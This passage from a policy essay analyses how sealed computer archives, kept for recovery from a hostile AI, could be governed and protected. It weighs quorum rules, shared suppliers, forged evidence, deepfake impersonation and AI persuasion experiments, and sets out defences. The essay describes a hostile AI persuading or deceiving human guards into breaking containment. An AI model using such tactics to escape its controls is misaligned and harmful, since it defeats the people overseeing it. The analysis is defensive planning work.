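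Publishing how each member voted would make members easier to punish. Several judges of the International Criminal Court were sanctioned for their part in the investigations concerning Palestine and Afghanistan. An archive body could publish its reasons and the vote count immediately and withhold the names for some years. That would protect honest members from retaliation, but it would also hide a member who always voted as one government wished.

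Making it harder to block an opening than to force one would deal with the most likely form of capture, but it would also make forcing one easier. The number of members needed to force an opening and the number needed to block one always add up to n + 1, which is thirteen for a body of twelve. With a quorum of five, an adversary needs eight members to block an opening but only five to open every archive. A low quorum is therefore better suited to the early stages of opening than to connecting.

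The expiry dates suggested earlier for orders to keep an archive shut would also help, provided that members could renew an order only with fresh evidence. Otherwise a captured body could renew its order every month, and the power to connect would never pass to the neighbouring regions. If the order lapsed, the neighbours could decide instead, though they might overrule a central body that was right to be cautious.

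A captured central body might still order the archives to open, so guards need a right to refuse. Wellerstein asks people who trust American officers to disobey a reckless nuclear order why they don't write that veto into the rules. He thinks improvised refusal may be the worst arrangement, because nobody knows in advance who will obey. The case for a written right is stronger for archives than for nuclear weapons, since guards who refuse leave the archive intact and can still open it the following week. The right would also give guards whom the adversary had bribed or threatened an excuse to refuse a legitimate order, but they could keep only their own archive shut.

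### Whether a wide quorum is a single target

Defenders of a global decision can reply that a body of twelve members in twelve countries is much harder to capture than a lone director. If an adversary has a 20 percent chance of capturing the director, and the same chance of capturing each of twelve independent members, the chance of capturing at least six members, enough to block an opening, is about 1.9 percent. The chance of capturing at least seven, enough to force an opening, is about 0.4 percent.

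Critics can answer that the members may not be independent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 survey which found that three companies handled 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, and it warns that their failures could affect many organisations at once. Three American companies control about 70 percent of Europe's cloud market, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026).

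Suppose, then, that the twelve members rely on three suppliers, with four members using each, and that whoever controls a supplier controls its four members. The adversary still has a 20 percent chance of capturing each supplier. It now needs two of the three, whether it wants to block an opening or force one:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

If all the members used one supplier, the chance would be 20 percent, the same as for the lone director. A higher quorum would not solve the problem. With a quorum of nine, the adversary would have to capture all three suppliers to force an opening, and the chance of that is 0.8 percent. But capturing any one supplier would be enough to block an opening, and the chance of capturing at least one is 48.8 percent.

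The example exaggerates a supplier's power over how people vote. Members who lose their email or their AI adviser can still think for themselves, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* holds that systems built on humans are less likely to fail together. But a member who cannot receive the evidence or send a vote has the same effect as one who refuses to approve an opening, so the concern about suppliers is much stronger for blocking an opening than for forcing one.

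An archive body could check how far the rejoinder applies to it by having each member list its suppliers, banks, advisers and main sources of funding. Auditors would then work out the smallest number of companies or governments whose loss would leave fewer than seven members able to vote. If that number were one or two, the wide quorum would be nearly as easy to block as a single director.

An exercise could also test the members' judgment. The organisers would plant the same false finding in the reports of a shared adviser, give some members the original evidence on paper, and compare the two groups' votes. They could also switch off a shared supplier without warning and count how many votes arrived on a request that clearly deserved approval. The International Criminal Court's 180-day licence is due to expire in April 2027. If the United States lets it lapse, the Court's ability to pay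 its staff and hold hearings will be the best available evidence of how well an international body can withstand losing its suppliers.

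## Tricking or coercing a single site into opening

An adversary that cannot capture the central body may still be able to trick or threaten the guards of one archive into opening it when it should stay shut, which is called an induced opening. Better security elsewhere makes this route more attractive. Gruetzemacher draws on research at RAND, an American policy institute, which suggests that good security engineering could force even a superintelligent AI to rely on methods that may fail or expose it, such as persuading people, and guards who can break a seal are obvious targets.

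### What the attacker gains

What an attacker gains depends on how far the guards go. If they unseal the archive, they may reveal its contents and no longer be sure that the reserve is clean. If they copy the software on a compromised computer, the attacker can alter the copies, which may be worse than destroying them because the region would later trust the altered software.

An attacker would gain the most from a newly connected machine that other regions trust. To get one, the attacker has to convince the guards that their region needs the archive and that connecting is safe. The region may really need the archive, so the attacker may only have to lie about safety.

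The opposite trick is to persuade the guards that all is well, so that they never open the archive. This requires less of them, since they only have to keep waiting. A forged message could promise the hospital new computers by Friday, and another could apologise for the delay a week later. An attacker could also send several false alarms for the guards to expose, hoping they would then dismiss a real one.

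### How hard each kind of evidence is to forge

The table lists evidence from easiest to hardest to forge. The order is a judgement, since nobody appears to have tested it with vault guards.

| Evidence | What a forger would need | What could mislead the guards even if it is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Phone call, email or video call | A sample of somebody's voice or face, or control of an account | The caller may be mistaken or under threat |
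| Public broadcast | Control of a transmitter, or the right radio signal | The broadcaster may be repeating a false report |
| Sensor readings | Control of the computers that collect them | A fault can look like an attack |
| Sealed printed code | A copy of the code sheet | The code identifies the sender but does not make the message true |
| Courier whom the guards know | A bribe, a threat or a lie that the courier believes | An honest courier may carry a false report |
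| The guards' own inspection | Real damage to the places they visit | It shows that the region needs help, but not that the attacker has gone |

The last row of the table matters most. Guards who walk to the hospital and find its computers dead have excellent evidence of need, which an attacker can fake only by disabling the computers. But evidence that it is safe to connect nearly always reaches a site second-hand, through one of the channels higher up the table. A site can therefore have hard-to-forge evidence for unsealing its archive, but hardly ever for connecting.

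*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) sorts the cues that forgers imitate into five groups: voices and faces, institutional details such as job titles, personal context, the apparent agreement of other people, and technical signs of where a message came from. It gives people's accuracy in spotting fakes as about 55.5 percent, slightly better than chance. Guards who receive all five cues in one video call should count them as a single piece of evidence, because one forger could have supplied them all.

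### The missile that was not coming

On the morning of 13 January 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency ran a missile drill during a shift change. The supervisor phoned the warning room and pretended to be US Pacific Command, the military headquarters that would report a real missile. The message began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also contained the words "This is not a drill", according to Fox News' *Worker who sent false missile alert believed threat was real*. At 8:07 one officer sent a live missile alert to the whole state.

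*False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018) reports that the officer who sent the alert picked the real one from a menu that also offered a test, then clicked "yes" when the software asked for confirmation. The officer recalled hearing "This is not a drill" but not the word "exercise", which everyone else in the room had heard clearly. The staff had practised the checklist 26 times, and colleagues said the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before.

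MPR News (2018) reported that the officer refused to speak to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator, which had to rely on a written statement. The FCC nevertheless concluded that the officer had believed the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

By 8:10 the head of the state's military department had confirmed with Pacific Command that nobody had launched a missile, according to the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018). The agency first told the public on social media at 8:20, and its correction did not reach phones until 8:45. Oliveira found that the checklist had no step for withdrawing a false alert, and that staff wrongly thought they had to consult the federal emergency agency first. The alarm also hindered the correction. NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final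 Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* quotes a state review which found that key officials could not reach one another because the mobile networks were saturated.

The Hawaii drill worked much as a forged order would, though it was not an attack. A caller imitated headquarters, and about a minute later one person sent an alert that nobody could recall. An archive is easier to protect from this kind of mistake because its guards do not have to act within minutes. But Hawaii took 38 minutes to correct the alert, which is a warning about rules that cover only opening. Guards who may unseal an archive on their own authority should also have written authority to stop and reseal it without asking anyone.

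### The sirens that would not stop

In the Dallas case, an attacker set off all 156 of the city's emergency sirens at 11:42 p.m. on 7 April 2017. Stengle (2017) reports in *Not so silent night* that they sounded about 15 times, for 90 seconds each, until officials shut down the whole system at 1:17 a.m. The emergency line took about 4,400 calls between 11:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., roughly twice its usual total for a whole night, and the longest wait was six minutes.

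Dallas officials first blamed hackers for setting off the city's emergency sirens but later said the attacker had used a radio signal rather than breaking into a computer network, according to StateTech's *Dallas Reveals Radio Signals, Not Network Hack, Triggered Emergency Sirens* (2017). The city added encryption when it restored the system. A site that relied on a broadcast signal without a secret code would have the same weakness, and one transmitter might reach many sites at once.

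Dallas had to shut its sirens off completely to end the false alarm, and officials hoped to restore them that Sunday. The attacker had in effect disabled the warning system for a day or so by setting it off. False alarms may also make people slower to believe real ones. Fowlkes (2018), an FCC official, told a congressional committee in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* that Hawaii's false alert had damaged the credibility of later warnings, but this was her judgement and she gave no measurement of it.

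### Impersonated officials

Criminals now use AI to imitate people in authority. Avatier's *Deepfake voice* reports that in May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors were using AI-generated voice messages to pose as senior American officials. The Jamaica Observer's *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Mexican authorities arrested a former state treasurer, several relatives and a bodyguard on suspicion of using cloned voices to extort money from judges, governors and presidential staff.

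A Singapore case is closer to what a site might face. The victim received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the cabinet office and joined a video meeting. There, deepfakes of the prime minister, the president, ministers and foreign diplomats discussed money for the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, according to Asia Today's *AI가 총리 얼굴 훔쳤다”…동남아 딥페이크 사기 확산*. A fake lawyer then explained how to transfer the funds. Beltran (2026) reports in *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise?* that the victim lost US$3.8 million. The dignitaries' apparent agreement was no extra evidence that the request was real, because the same criminals had faked them all.

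That victim was a private citizen. In the nearest case involving people with relevant experience, the deception required no obvious special technology. According to UA.News' *Russian pranksters impersonated Umerov and deceived OpenAI executives*, two Russian pranksters posed as the Ukrainian official Rustem Umerov on a 17-minute video call with three OpenAI staff who worked on security policy and strategy. All three had worked for governments or international bodies, and two said they had met Umerov before. The caller kept his camera off throughout. The pranksters had first deceived a Ukrainian official in San Francisco, who then arranged the call in good faith.

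Guards could easily make the same mistake by trusting a request because a known neighbour had passed it on. However, the call caused OpenAI only some embarrassment, and the three might have been more careful if somebody had asked them to do something irreversible.

Interpol advises people to avoid rushing, call back on a known number and agree on a code phrase in advance, according to UA.News' *Interpol Issues Warning About Fraud Involving Artificial Intelligence*. Calling back works against a criminal who controls only one end of the line, but a hostile AI inside the telephone network might answer the second call too. The code phrase would still help if the guards had never said it near a networked device.

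### What the experiments measured

Listeners are poor at detecting cloned voices. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, participants judged whether two recordings were of the same person. When one recording was a clone of the other speaker, the typical participant said yes about 83 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for two different people who sounded alike. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found that listeners labelled clones as human 70 percent of the time and real voices 72 percent. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people judging scam calls were right only 37.5 percent of the time, but the sample is too small to add much.

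*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on persuasion. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI model or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had time to prepare and could earn cash bonuses. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else, and the AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

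The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters using the AI that had beaten them. The AI kept a lead of 4.1 points, but the lead disappeared when the AI had to write replies of about 50 words and wait about a minute and a half before sending each one. Its advantage seems to come mainly from the number of claims it can make. Participants also largely could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, but this offers an archive little protection because a guard has to stay persuaded only until the seal is broken.

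In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions after a conversation with an AI model that lasted about seven minutes on average. In two experiments, the share who signed was 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points higher than among people who had chatted about a neutral subject. The methods that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was mostly among people who already supported the cause. An attacker might therefore have the most success with a guard who already wanted to open the archive.

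An attacker could also train a model to persuade. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and found that additional training could raise persuasiveness by up to 51 percent.

These experiments don't show how often trained guards would break a seal. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, with no orders to refuse, no colleague beside them and almost nothing at stake. Signing something or making a small donation is also a much smaller step than handing over a region's last clean computers. But guards could face pressures the experiments didn't include, such as threats to their families or a request made while their local hospital was failing. The results are still good reason not to rely on guards to recognize voices or resist argument.

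### Picking the weakest site

Under local authority, an attacker who wants any one archive open can choose which site to target. Suppose a forged emergency has a 2 percent chance of fooling the staff at each of eleven sites and a 30 percent chance at the twelfth. The attacker will target the twelfth and succeed 30 percent of the time, although the average across all twelve is only about 4 percent. Further training at the other eleven would not lower the attacker's chance of success.

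If the sites are equally good, the attacker can try them all. The table shows the attacker's chance of success when it needs one site, when it needs seven votes out of twelve, and when a single forged signal fools either every site or none.

| Chance of fooling each site | One site is enough | Seven separate sites must agree | One signal fools all or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 0.005% | 10% |
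| 30% | 98.6% | 3.9% | 30% |

A quorum is excellent protection if an attacker has to deceive each site separately, but most of the benefit disappears if the sites all rely on the same evidence, as it does with honest mistakes.

The 72 percent figure also assumes that a failed attempt at one site does not lower the attacker's chances at the others. If the first site to detect a forgery could warn the others in time, the attacker would get little more than one good try, and its chance of success would fall towards 10 percent. This is a strong reason to keep a radio or courier link between sites, even where each may decide alone. The warnings would need their own codes, or the attacker could forge them too.

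Separate votes also help against false reassurance. To block a needed opening, the attacker would have to reassure at least six of the twelve sites. With a 30 percent chance at each, it would succeed about 12 percent of the time if the other sites all voted correctly. Under local authority, each region's archive would have a 30 percent chance of staying shut. But one false report that reassured every voter would keep all twelve archives closed, even where guards could see hospitals failing nearby. The rules could prevent this in part by letting those guards carry out the early stages of opening on their own.

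### Defences at the site

Hawaii's agency responded by requiring two people to approve every alert. Since everyone else in the room had heard the word "exercise", a second person would probably have prevented the mistake. Suppose each guard at an archive has a 10 percent chance of believing a forged emergency and a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a real one. If they judge independently, requiring two guards to agree cuts the chance of opening for a forged emergency to 1 percent, but raises the chance of staying closed in a real one to 19 percent, because either guard can refuse. Requiring any two of three guards to agree makes both chances 2.8 percent.

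That improvement depends on the guards using different evidence. One could visit the hospital while another checks the printed code, which might take a few hours.

The same rule helps against coercion, where a guard knows the opening is wrong but is afraid to refuse. If opening the archive takes any two of three people, and the three live apart, an attacker who threatens one can neither force an opening nor prevent one. Gruetzemacher suggests a similar rule for restarting power after an emergency shutdown, in which two people each prove their identity in several physical ways. A time lock that nobody on site can shorten would also make threats less useful, though a one-day lock would delay every genuine opening by a day.

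A longer wait, with notice to other sites, gives neighbours a chance to expose a forgery. With a three-day wait, the hospital in the earlier example would have its tested machines on day 14 instead of day 11. If couriers had to carry the notice, taking two or three days each way, the wait would need to be about twice as long, but the news would be kept from any dormant program monitoring for signs of recovery. Neighbours should be able to send evidence but not to veto an opening without it, since a forged objection could otherwise keep the archive shut. For unsealing, a wait of more than a few days would probably do more harm through missed openings than it prevented.

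To protect the original film, staff would copy it, return the original to the vault and test only the copy. This would keep the original safe if an attacker contaminated the copy, but it would not protect the computers. Copying took two days in the earlier example and adds no delay to a plan that already includes it.

An isolated room with no phones or network cables makes it harder for an attacker to see the contents or talk to the people handling them. A second team outside could gather evidence and pass in short handwritten notes. The experiment with slowed-down replies suggests that this limit on communication would remove much of an AI's advantage over a human persuader. An AI could still persuade the guards, because the slowed AI was as persuasive as a coached debater, and the petition study found no sign that packing in information was what made people act. Isolation also makes missed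 openings more likely, since people who hear little from outside may not learn how bad things have become.

Training may help too. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) had participants play the part of an AI model in training before they met a persuasive one. It reports that this lowered the persuasive AI's success rate overall, though the groups were too small to show the effect in each situation separately. An afternoon of training would delay a site very little.

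The strongest protection against losing everything is a second sealed set of hardware and data, with different guards and its own locks. If someone tricked or coerced the guards into opening one set, only that set would be spoiled. Guards might also be less afraid to open the first set, and so less likely to keep it closed when it was needed. But a second set is expensive. A region that can afford forty trusted computers must either buy forty more or manage with twenty at first. The second set would also need its own secret keys.

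### Exercises with forged emergencies

Regions could test how well guards resist manipulation by staging fake emergencies with cloned voices, false sensor readings and a persuasive AI model. The tests would also include simulated emergencies in which guards should open the archive, so that a site couldn't get a perfect score by refusing every request. The test team would compare results for guards deciding alone and under the two-of-three rule, and for guards who could talk freely with the AI and those who received only short notes from it.

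Such exercises can go wrong, as happened in Hawaii. Oliveira recommended that drill messages never contain the phrases used in a real attack. That is sensible for practising a checklist, but guards who hear the word "exercise" know that nothing is at stake, so a clearly labelled drill cannot show whether they would fall for a forgery. A safer design would get the guards' consent months beforehand, use a training vault with dummy contents, and place an inspector at the door with authority to stop the exercise.

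Five forged emergencies at each of twelve sites would give 60 trials. If the guards never opened and the trials were independent, the regions could be 95 percent confident that forgeries of that quality would succeed less than about 5 percent of the time. As in the false-alarm drills suggested earlier, the team should also send one identical forgery to all twelve sites on the same day. If separate forgeries fooled one site in twelve but the identical one fooled eight, a quorum of seven would have approved the opening, and the regions could not yet trust a vote to connect.
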